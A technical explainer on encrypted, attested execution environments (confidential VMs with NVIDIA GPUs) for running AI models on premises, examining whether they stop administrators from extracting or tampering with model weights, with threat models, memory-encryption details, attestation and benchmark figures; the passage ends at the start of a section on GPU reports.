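# Encrypted read-only execution environments for AI models: can they prevent extraction or tampering?

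## What is being protected, from whom, and what the claim says

An encrypted read-only environment runs an AI model on a machine whose administrator should not be able to copy or change the model. The model arrives encrypted, and the processor decrypts it only inside a hardware-isolated area that has proved which software it runs. That software comes from a system image that nobody can alter. Demand comes from both customers and model developers. Some organisations must keep their data on their own premises because of regulation, sovereignty or the volume of data, which Google Cloud says used to shut them out of the latest AI technology. Model developers are reluctant to give an expensive model to a customer whose system administrator could copy it.

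Products of this kind are on the market. In May 2026 Dell Technologies announced that customers could run Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Dell servers in their own buildings, inside a confidential computing environment (explained below). According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the AI developer SpaceXAI uses NVIDIA's hardware to protect proprietary models on Dell machines, and the voice AI company Deepgram does the same in regulated on-premises settings.

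### What a deployed model consists of

The largest part of a model on a server is its weights, the numbers learned in training. The biggest models of 2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs. The architecture fixes the order and layout of the operations, such as matrix multiplications, that combine the weights with a user's input. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run a copy of the model.

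Besides these two, there is the inference code that loads the weights and handles requests, the configuration, and usually a system prompt, which is text the operator places before every conversation. Weights, architecture, code, configuration and system prompt together make up the model logic, meaning everything that determines how the model behaves. A thief can ignore most of these parts, but a saboteur can target any of them. For example, rewriting the system prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights.

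### Why a running model is exposed

Encryption protects data on disk and in transit, but a processor normally needs the decrypted values to compute on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that inference therefore needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would remove that need, but they judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

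The decrypted weights therefore stay in memory for as long as the model runs. On an ordinary machine, the host can read that memory. The host consists of the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes the same problem for prompts, which sit in plaintext where the host and anyone with privileged access can reach them. An administrator who wants the model doesn't need to break the disk encryption, because the server decrypts the file during normal operation. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a single drive.

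### Confidential computing and the trusted execution environment

The proposed defense is confidential computing, which protects data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). This definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. The hardware isolates a TEE's memory from all other software on the machine and usually encrypts it. "Attested" means that the chip signs a report of what it has loaded, which a remote party can check before trusting the environment.

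The Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that gives some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use, and cannot add, remove or alter that data or the code. Unauthorised parties can include the host, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

Those three do not include secrecy of the code, which the Consortium lists among the extras that some TEEs provide. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, attributes this to the processor's need for an unencrypted program to start with, although that program can then fetch more code from encrypted storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with a generic loader that contains no secrets, because anyone can reverse-engineer its image, and then sending it the weights and architecture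 as encrypted data. This protects the model's most valuable parts as confidential data, but the inference code gets the same protection only if the owner encrypts it too. Fortanix, a vendor of key-management systems, says that it encrypts weights, code and configuration.

TEEs come in two main forms. Some, such as Intel's SGX, protect part of one program. Others protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), usually with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. ANSSI notes that the first form lacks support for specialised hardware such as GPUs, which large models need. Most designs for AI therefore pair a CVM with GPU confidential computing, a mode in which an NVIDIA GPU joins the protected boundary and traffic between the CVM and the GPU is encrypted. However, a CVM includes a complete guest operating system inside the boundary, and a flaw anywhere in it may expose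 the weights.

Buyers may see such a system called a "read-only encrypted execution vault" or something similar, which is a description rather than a standard technical category. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* uses "digital vault" as a metaphor for a TEE. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, calls any dedicated deployment of its models a vault, including a standard version that doesn't encrypt data in use. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the encrypted version consists of a CVM, an attested GPU in confidential-computing mode, a read-only root filesystem whose contents are covered by hardware-backed measurements, and a policy on what may run inside. Whatever the label, the system to examine is confidential computing plus an immutable system image. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* complains that people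 also use the established terms "TEE", "secure enclave" and "confidential computing" interchangeably, in ways that hide what each one does.

### Grades of attacker

A remote user, who sends requests and reads answers, has the least power. The hardware boundary does not block this access, because answers are meant to cross it.

A host administrator can create and stop virtual machines, modify a workload before it starts and, on an ordinary server, read and write its memory while it runs. ANSSI calls protection from an untrusted hypervisor the core value of confidential computing and says no other hardware-based protection against such an administrator is commercially available.

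Someone with physical access to the machine can also read and write the memory modules directly, tap or alter the traffic between components and, with enough skill, extract secrets from the chip. The term "privileged attacker" covers both this person and an administrator who controls the machine's software. In a cloud data centre, they may be different employees under different controls. When a model runs on a customer's own premises, the customer employs both.

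An insider at the model's owner may get around the TEE by reaching the weights before they are encrypted, an old backup, or the system that holds the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and their encryption key, and edits the access policy to gain access, all without the TEE failing. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that an owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of training.

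ANSSI adds two attackers. One is another tenant on a shared machine, whom ordinary virtual machines should already stop. The other is the chip's manufacturer or someone in its supply chain, who could copy the private keys that all the other protections depend on. No design examined here claims to stop the manufacturer.

### Two aims that marketing merges

The same hardware can protect two different things. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the data aspect, which keeps a user's inputs and outputs confidential, from the model aspect, which keeps the weights and architecture confidential. A system may implement either or both, and each needs its own design because the data take different paths. For example, if a cloud provider decrypts a customer's prompt before passing it to a model inside a TEE, the weights may be safe from the provider, but the prompt is not.

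Cohere's encrypted vault, launched on 16 September 2026, pursues the first aim. A Cohere executive told Kerner that "no one, including Cohere" can see customer data, meaning prompts and responses. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* lists open models such as Gemma and Qwen among those the vault runs. Their weights don't need to be kept secret because anyone can download them. The hardware still shields the memory that holds them, but only as a by-product.

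NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models on self-hosted virtual machines, last updated in June 2026, adds the second aim. NVIDIA says the model provider keeps exclusive control of weights and source code even though the model runs on the customer's premises. According to NVIDIA, a cloud interface protects the provider's property, open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for controlling where weights may be decrypted. At the release, an OPAQUE executive said that other products protect the customer from the model, while this one "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

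The adversary and the party that has to check the hardware's evidence both depend on what the design is meant to protect. In Cohere's design, the customer's software checks the evidence before sending a prompt. In NVIDIA's, a key-release service checks it before releasing the key to the weights.

The two aims also conflict, because a boundary that stops the customer from seeing the weights also stops the customer from watching what the provider's software does with the prompts. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way distrust among model owners, infrastructure providers and data owners, in which the infrastructure provider also has reason to fear a malicious workload. Attestation is supposed to resolve this distrust, but it shows only which program is running, not whether that program is trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore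 want every party to be able to audit the loader's source code. NVIDIA is less strict and says the parties can agree on signed and measured builds without unrestricted review of each other's code, though high-assurance deployments may still require that review.

### Extraction and tampering

A defence against extraction may do little against tampering, and vice versa. Extraction means obtaining the weights, or a model that behaves nearly the same. Tampering means making unauthorised changes to what the model computes, whether through its weights, code, configuration, inputs or outputs. Of the Consortium's three properties, data confidentiality addresses extraction and the two integrity properties address tampering.

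Vendors cover tampering less consistently than extraction. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that some vendors treat integrity, rollback and replay attacks as in scope and others do not. Rollback and replay attacks restore or repeat old data. Tampering matters even when a model's weights are public, because customers who use the model through an encrypted vault still have reason to care whether the genuine model is answering.

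### The claim as an argument

Vendors state the claim flatly. "The model is secure", NVIDIA concludes, against the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator. Fortanix writes that even privileged operators "cannot observe or extract" what happens inside. The strongest wording appears in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which passes on a digital-asset company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access. Spelled out, the conclusion that even the machine's administrator can neither copy nor change the model needs six premises:

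1. Outside the protected boundary, the weights exist only as ciphertext.
2. The decryption key reaches only code that the model's owner has approved.
3. Nobody can change what the owner approved.
4. Privileged software on the host cannot cross the boundary.
5. Nor can a person who holds the hardware.
6. Nothing that legitimately leaves the boundary, answers included, gives the model away.

A single failed premise can be enough to break the protection. For example, if the third fails, altered code inside the boundary could write the weights out even if the other five hold. The sixth premise matters only for preventing extraction, while the fourth and fifth matter for preventing both extraction and tampering.

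The vendors' own threat models support only a weaker version of the claim. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and Cohere's *Security Model* both describe what the designs do not cover, and the Consortium separately defines the limits of the technology in general.

| Attack | NVIDIA | Cohere | Confidential Computing Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator reads memory | Covered | Covered | In scope |
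| Side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) | Excluded | Residual risk | Protection assumes that none is exploitable |
| Monitoring a memory bus, plugging in a device | Excluded with all physical attack | Not mentioned | In scope |
| Invasive work on the chip | Excluded with all physical attack | Residual risk | Out of scope |
| Operator switches the machine off | Excluded | Residual risk | Out of scope |

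The sources differ on the third row. The Consortium counts bus monitoring as a basic physical attack that confidential computing should address, while NVIDIA excludes all physical attacks. Cohere describes the residual risk as "deep physical access", such as power analysis and chip probing, but placing a device on the memory bus requires much shallower access. A customer who reads only the Consortium's general definition could expect protection that NVIDIA has ruled out.

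NVIDIA calls the model secure in the same reference architecture that lists the exclusions. The exclusions remove the fifth premise and part of the fourth. They also cover a compromised key-release administrator, on whom the second premise depends, and vulnerable inference code inside the CVM, which could undo the third or the sixth. NVIDIA also qualifies the remaining claim, saying that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not see weights or keys "through normal platform control". The gaps matter somewhat less for Cohere's aim, because an attacker who breaks into one vault gets that customer's prompts, while an attacker who extracts a proprietary model's weights has them permanently.

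ANSSI is more cautious than either vendor. It values confidential computing as an added layer of defence but judges it not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, the attacker the claim is about. The Consortium aims to make attacks on a TEE by the platform's owner or operator economically unviable, with the caveat that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. Whether an attack is viable depends on the value of the target, so even an expensive attack can be worthwhile when a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

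Testing the claim requires examining each of its six premises. The first already raises a difficulty, because the weights must be decrypted for the processor to use them.

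## What encryption covers while a model runs

The first premise is that the weights exist only as ciphertext outside the protected boundary. Whether this holds depends on where the processor decrypts them and who could access the plaintext there. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 70 GB of weights that must travel from a disk to a GPU through parts of the machine that the host controls.

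### The path of one block of weights

Software moves a model to the GPU in small blocks. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, logged transfers on a confidential machine and found blocks of about 517 KB. At that size a 70 GB model makes about 135,000 blocks. On a machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU, each block takes this route:

| Place | Form | Key | Who can get the plaintext |
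|---|---|---|---|
| File on disk | Ciphertext | Model owner's key | Holders of that key |
| Shared buffer through which the CVM reads its disk or network | Ciphertext | Model owner's key | Holders of that key |
| CPU registers and caches | Plaintext | None | Software in the CVM |
| The CVM's private memory | Ciphertext | The CVM's memory key | Software in the CVM |
| Staging buffer in shared memory | Ciphertext | Session key | The CVM and the GPU |
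| PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU | Ciphertext | Session key | The CVM and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | None | GPU programs and firmware working for the CVM |

Software in the CVM decrypts the block with the owner's key. From then on, the CPU's memory controller encrypts it with a second key whenever it leaves the chip for the memory modules. NVIDIA's software then encrypts it with a third key for transfer to the GPU. This last encryption is needed because the CPU normally bars devices from a CVM's private memory, so the CVM leaves the data in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which both the GPU and the host can read.

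An administrator who copies the file, dumps the staging buffer or records the PCIe traffic gets ciphertext. The plaintext exists only inside the CPU chip and the GPU. Highly privileged software in the CVM can reach it in both places, because the CVM controls the GPU and can order it to copy data back. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, IBM Research and Ohio State University, MLSys 2026) therefore concludes that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

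A 70 GB model is a tight fit for an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier preprint from the same group (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), gives 90% as an example of the share of memory that the GPU can set aside as protected. That would be 72 GB, leaving 2 GB for everything else the model needs while it answers. A real deployment would use a bigger GPU or split the model over several, and splitting it would mean also protecting the link between the GPUs.

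### How the CPU encrypts memory

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps memory encryption keys inside the chip. A small security processor on the CPU generates a random key for each CVM and loads it into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Every memory request carries a number that identifies the virtual machine, which the controller uses to pick the key. Data in the caches stays in plaintext because encrypting on every cache access would be too slow. Two CVMs started from the same image get different keys, so the same weights produce different ciphertext in each. Intel's TDX also gives each CVM its own key inside the chip.

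Both use the AES cipher in a mode called XTS, although AMD's first SEV-SNP processors used a close relative called XEX. The controller encrypts 16 bytes at a time. For a plaintext P, the ciphertext is

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption with the CVM's key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit (exclusive or), and T is a mask that the controller computes from the memory address. The mask makes the same 16 bytes look different at different addresses. An attacker who moves ciphertext from one address to another gets garbage when the controller decrypts it.

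The encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data but can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier value. This reveals little about weights, which don't change after loading, but keys and user data in the same memory do change, and researchers have built practical attacks that exploit these patterns. AMD's newer processors can hide the ciphertext from host software, but not from someone who taps the memory modules.

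Engineers can avoid determinism by mixing a counter into the encryption and raising it with every write, so that the same data never encrypts the same way twice. They can also store an authentication tag with each piece of data to expose changes. But the counters have to be stored too, and an attacker who can restore old data can also restore its old counter and tag. A tree of checks over all the counters, with its top stored inside the chip, defends against this replay.

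Intel's original SGX used counters and a tree in this way, for protected memory that never exceeded 512 MB. In 2021 Intel raised the limit on its server processors to 512 GB each, or about 1 TB in a two-processor machine, and replaced the counters and the tree with plain AES-XTS because checking a larger tree would have slowed memory reads too much. If each node of a tree covers eight nodes below it, covering 2,000 times as much memory takes about four more levels, and a read may have to check every level. A 70 GB model is about 140 times the old limit, so running large models in CPU-based TEEs at a tolerable speed depended on dropping the tree. TDX also works without the counters and the tree. It can attach a short tag to each line of memory to detect altered data, but the tag doesn't reveal when an old line has been restored together with its old tag.

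AMD protects memory integrity by checking who owns each page. A system-wide table has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, recording which virtual machine owns the page and the address at which that machine should see it. The processor checks the table whenever the CVM uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write there. If the hypervisor swaps in another page, the processor raises a fault because the entry doesn't match or the CVM has not yet accepted the page. According to Asad and colleagues, a CVM that reads a private page therefore sees what it last wrote or gets an error. The entries for 70 GB of memory take up only about 270 MB.

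The processor checks ownership only on memory requests that pass through it, so someone who changes the contents of a memory module by other means never triggers the checks. Protection against replay therefore covers only attacks by software. Memory encryption provides confidentiality against both software and physical attackers, although its determinism weakens this protection.

### How the GPU joins the protected boundary

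Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct NVIDIA's design because most of it is closed. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to log its exchanges with the GPU, loaded altered libraries to observe the closed parts from outside, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They ran their tests on an AMD server with SEV-SNP, with one H100 assigned to a CVM.

The compute protected region is the part of GPU memory that holds the model and the data. Once a GPU program has touched this region, the hardware blocks it from using any memory outside the region and raises a fault if it tries, so an ordinary program cannot write plaintext to unprotected memory. Data leaves the region only through engines that encrypt it. The copy engines do most of this work, and they also decrypt and check data coming in.

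Several small processors on the GPU set this up. The first one to start checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the next, the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. A processor called SEC2 appears to create the protected region and sign the attestation report, although NVIDIA has not always attributed those jobs to the same processor. Gu and colleagues point out that all of these processors lie inside the trusted boundary, so which one does which job doesn't affect security. The trusted computing base therefore includes a good deal of NVIDIA firmware that outsiders cannot inspect.

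Before any data moves, the driver in the CVM and the GPU System Processor establish a shared secret through a handshake. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from it. Six serve the GPU System Processor, six serve SEC2, and 32 serve the copy engines, with separate keys for each of eight engines, for each direction, and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The keys disappear when the driver shuts down, according to NVIDIA's (2025) operations guide for confidential GPUs. A new session then needs a full reset, which wipes the GPU. Without the reset, an administrator could detach the GPU from one CVM and attach it to their own machine with the weights still in memory.

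Traffic between CPU and GPU uses AES-GCM, which has the counters and tags that CPU memory lacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that each message has its own counter value, so identical messages look different once encrypted. The receiver recomputes the authentication tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. It also keeps its own count instead of relying on the one it receives, so it rejects a recorded message that someone resends. Counters add little overhead here because messages travel in order. They would add more for memory, which programs read and write in any order.

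AES-GCM is secure only if the same counter value is never used twice with one key. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces the keys automatically. But release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) listed key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the eight-GPU mode of the older Hopper generation. NVIDIA warned that a sophisticated attacker with administrator access could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and advised restarting the CVM to get new keys. Nobody has shown that such an attack works against AES in practice.

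A firewall also blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory region and most of its control registers. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator can read and change both the registers and the memory directly over PCIe. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly four million positions in the register space, once with protection off and once with it on. With protection off, 7.94% returned a value. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, returned a value. NVIDIA has to leave a few open so that the host can manage the card, but it doesn't document what they do, and the researchers asked it to.

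Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between CVM and GPU and found weaknesses in several, mostly exposing bookkeeping data rather than contents. AI programs copy their data to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software, so its traffic matters most for weights. The study could not assess that traffic because CUDA's code is closed. Asad and Grunseid supply part of the missing evidence. They counted calls to the decryption library while 8.25 GiB moved from a GPU back to its CVM. The library decrypted 8.44 GiB, so most of that traffic must have been encrypted when it crossed the link.

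### Whether GPU memory and GPU-to-GPU links are encrypted

The GPU has to compute on plaintext, but the data could still be encrypted in the GPU's memory chips, as it is in CPU memory, and while it travels between GPUs. Published accounts disagree on whether it is, and the answer varies between NVIDIA's three generations with confidential computing: Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin.

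| | Hopper | Blackwell B200, B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU–GPU links | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| On-package memory | Not encrypted | Not documented, probably not encrypted | Not documented |

On Hopper, NVIDIA left the memory unencrypted. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's engineers considered them out of reach of common physical tools such as interposers, small circuits that an attacker places between a memory module and its socket. Gu and colleagues, working outside NVIDIA, also found that the H100 protects its memory by access control alone. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues call this highly impractical, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes it.

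Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps the weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their paper measures speed and explicitly leaves security untested. NVIDIA's own documents suggest otherwise. The addition that Nertney and Mandakolathur list for Blackwell over Hopper in a multi-GPU machine is encryption of the links between GPUs. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes do mention encrypted traffic to video memory, but only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. That card's memory sits outside the GPU package, where an interposer could work, so it makes sense that NVIDIA encrypts the traffic there. The B200 and B300 most likely rely on access control, as Hopper does.

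The links between GPUs are a clearer case. NVIDIA calls them NVLink. When eight Hopper GPUs work for one CVM, the traffic on these links is in plaintext, as both the white paper and the release notes state. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent confirmed that a physical attack could expose this data, but added that NVLink is proprietary and that equipment to decode it may be hard to get. Blackwell encrypts the links with dedicated hardware, according to a reply in another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

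On Hopper, the weights are exposed indirectly. Each GPU receives its share of them over the encrypted PCIe link, but in eight-GPU mode an attacker who can tap the NVLink connections between GPUs can read what passes over them. This traffic is mostly intermediate results, which are sensitive because they depend on users' prompts. In principle, they could also reveal weights. Much of a language model consists of multiplying inputs by matrices of weights, and anyone who collects enough matching inputs and outputs of one such step can solve for its matrix. Neither NVIDIA's documents nor the work of Gu and colleagues describes a published attack of this kind on NVLink.

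Rubin extends the boundary from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain that spans 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections, and VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus and the entire NVLink network. NVIDIA also says the design protects the GPU's memory, which could mean encryption or access control. The rack also needed a new CPU. NVIDIA's overview of the Rubin platform lists confidential computing as supported on the new Vera CPU but not on its predecessor, Grace. Blackwell deployments instead pair up to eight GPUs with an Intel or AMD processor. Eight B200s can hold about 1.4 trillion weights at one byte each, so most large models still fit.

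NVIDIA's documents also differ on which attackers the encryption should stop. The threat model for self-hosted models excludes all physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated physical attacks and aim to protect against interposers on PCIe and CPU memory.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal speed, based on its own tests of Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced output per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. The average loss over the seven load levels was 2.8% with long prompts and 4.9% with short ones, so 98% is near the best result. The tests also used two patches to the serving software that NVIDIA helped develop for confidential mode. The baseline ran without an optional feature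 that speeds up data exchange between GPUs, which may have made the slowdown look smaller than it would be in an ordinary deployment.

Others have measured larger losses. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla tested two models on a confidential machine rented from Google Cloud. Throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% below normal speed. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them as a share of the confidential speed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Llama 2 models on an H100 and, separately, on Intel processors without a GPU.

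| Measured by | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0–17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |

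The arithmetic on the GPU takes almost no extra time, since it runs on plaintext in the GPU's own memory. The slowdown comes from communication, and the differences in the table mostly reflect how much communication each setup needs. Asad and Grunseid measured one part of this slowdown. The CPU sends an encrypted command each time it tells the GPU to start a piece of work, which takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. A popular serving program issued about 185 such commands in every step, and each step generated one token (a word or part of a word) for each of eight simultaneous requests. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Bundling the commands so that the GPU replays them as one unit removes most of the loss. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

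Standard software also loses time when it reads back each new token. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the last one is still on its way to the CPU. In confidential mode, the copy through the staging buffer forces the GPU to wait, which explains the losses of 34% to 39% on a single B200. After Asad and Grunseid applied patches that move the copying to a separate worker, the loss fell below 1% in most tests. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of their losses, but untuned software is a plausible explanation.

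Software updates can't remove the overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic. Encryption reduces the bandwidth between B200 GPUs by 10% to 18%, and how much a user notices depends on how the operator divides the model. When Asad and Grunseid split the model's attention layers across GPUs, which makes the GPUs exchange results at every layer, the performance loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts became longer. With a different model, divided so that each GPU computed attention on its own, the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. Training a model on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% less efficient. Chrapek and colleagues saw the same pattern on CPUs, where losses roughly doubled with a second processor, partly because the link between the two must encrypt all traffic.

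Loading the model moves more data between CPU and GPU than any other step. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB per second from CPU to GPU on an ordinary machine. In confidential mode, they report about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another. At these speeds, the 70 GB model would take 1.4 seconds to load normally and between 7 and 20 seconds in confidential mode. One CPU core does all the encryption for a GPU, and adding threads made the transfer slower. The delay is negligible for an operator who loads a model once and serves it for weeks, but noticeable for one who keeps switching models on the same GPU.

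Newer hardware can work without the staging buffer. Blackwell GPUs support a standard under which the CPU lets the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly and the PCIe hardware encrypts the link. The CPU, firmware and drivers must support it too, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still described it as a future alternative. It would make transfers faster and keep copies of the weights out of memory that the host can read.

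### Computing without ever decrypting

Unlike the protections above, two cryptographic methods avoid creating plaintext anywhere in the machine. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer that has the encryptions of two numbers a and b produce encryptions of a + b and a × b without the key. Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and programmers can approximate the remaining functions with those two operations, so in theory a machine could run a whole model this way. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of every number and work out the result together. No single computer can recover the numbers unless enough of them collude.

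With either method, an administrator with full control of one machine, including its memory chips, would find nothing usable to steal. But Chrapek and colleagues conclude that running a language model under homomorphic encryption is infeasible, and that multi-party computation has similar practical problems. They put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, in both time and data size, and note that even small image-recognition networks need minutes for one result. They measured neither method on a language model, so the figure is only an order of magnitude. At that factor, a model that normally produces a word every 200 milliseconds, about reading speed, would need 33 minutes per word. The 70 GB of weights, if they were encrypted too, could grow to 700 TB.

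| | Slowdown | Plaintext in the machine | Detects altered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with GPU | About 1–20%, more if untuned | Yes, inside the CPU and GPU | Yes, within its threat model |
| Homomorphic encryption | Up to 10,000 times | No | No |

The last column matters for the claim about tampering. Chrapek and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption doesn't protect integrity. The host can't read the weights, but it can run a different calculation on them and return the result, and the owner can't detect this through the encryption alone.

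Homomorphic encryption is also poorly suited to a model on a customer's premises. It works better when a user sends encrypted prompts to a company that runs its own model. If the model's owner encrypts the weights and the customer's machine computes on them, the answers come out encrypted under the owner's key. The customer would have to send every answer to the owner for decryption, losing the privacy that was the reason for running the model locally. More complex schemes split the key between the two, but then both must take part in every answer. With multi-party computation, a customer who owned all the computers would hold all the shares and could reconstruct the weights, so the model's owner or a third party would have to keep at least one computer connected for as long as the model runs.

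A TEE avoids this dependence because the customer's machine receives the key itself and can decrypt the weights locally.

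## How the decryption key is released only to approved code

The customer's machine can decrypt the weights only after it receives the key. The claim's second premise is that the key reaches only code the model's owner has approved. The owner can't inspect the machine, and the administrator could fake almost anything its software reports, so proof that it is running approved code has to come from the chip.

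Engineers call this exchange remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, defines its roles. The attester, here the CVM with its GPU, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The relying party, here the service that holds the key, acts on the verifier's result. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer ships an encrypted machine-learning model to customers, who may themselves be attackers, and releases the key only after attestation succeeds.

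### Starting and measuring the image

In the launch process described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider prepares a guest image containing the operating system and inference server, and delivers it with the encrypted weights. Any component that can reach plaintext weights, prompts or answers has to run inside the attested boundary. The provider also gives the key-release service a policy that lists acceptable measurements and can set a minimum firmware version. The customer's operator then starts the image on approved hardware.

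The operator controls this step completely and could start a different image. Attestation doesn't prevent that, but it makes the change detectable. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file so that nobody can, in practice, find a second file with the same string. In measured boot, the chip hashes the CVM's firmware while loading it into protected memory. The firmware then hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for the programs that follow. Birkholz and colleagues add the condition that no stage may alter its own measurement, because a corrupted stage could otherwise replace its hash with the expected one.

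Intel's TDX meets this condition by keeping the measurements in registers outside the CVM's control. The security firm CENSUS examined them on a Google Cloud machine with an H100 GPU, and CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) identifies four kinds of field that a verifier should check:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module, Intel's code for managing CVMs |
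| MRTD | Hash of the CVM's initial memory, typically its firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Hashes added during start-up and afterwards |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software in the CVM fills in |

Software can add to the RTMR registers but cannot set them to a value of its choice. To record a component with hash h, the hardware replaces the register's value R with

R′ = H(R, h)

where H hashes the two values together. The final value therefore depends on every recorded component and on the order in which they started. The inference server usually sits on a larger disk image, and a hash of that disk can go into the kernel's settings. Measuring the settings then fixes the contents of the disk as well.

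The owner has to know the correct measurements before the launch or else accept whatever the machine first reports. To test whether these can be calculated in advance, CENSUS built an Ubuntu image that bundled the kernel, its settings and its start-up files, then compared the expected measurements with those in a live report. RTMR1 matched exactly. A Google tool reproduced the firmware measurement, although parts of the firmware's source remained closed. CENSUS did not calculate RTMR0 in advance because it varies with events during start-up.

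### The CPU's signed report

A remote party can rely on the measurements only if the chip has signed them, they are recent, and they come from the machine asking for the key. To guarantee this, the CVM asks the key-release service for a challenge, a random value that the service accepts only once. The CVM then generates a key pair, called the transport key, and keeps the private half in its protected memory. It puts a hash of the challenge and the public half into REPORTDATA, so one signature covers the measurements, the challenge and the transport key.

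On Intel machines, only other software on the same machine can check the report a CVM produces. A quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed SGX program that runs outside the CVM, turns it into a report that anyone can verify. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key. A second key, unique to the processor, signs the attestation key, and a chain of certificates connects that second key to Intel's root certificate. AMD's processors sign the report with a chip-specific key that AMD certifies.

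A remote verifier follows the chain from the signature to the root. It also downloads the manufacturer's lists of revoked certificates and current firmware versions, because a genuine chip may be running firmware with a known flaw.

### The GPU's signed report

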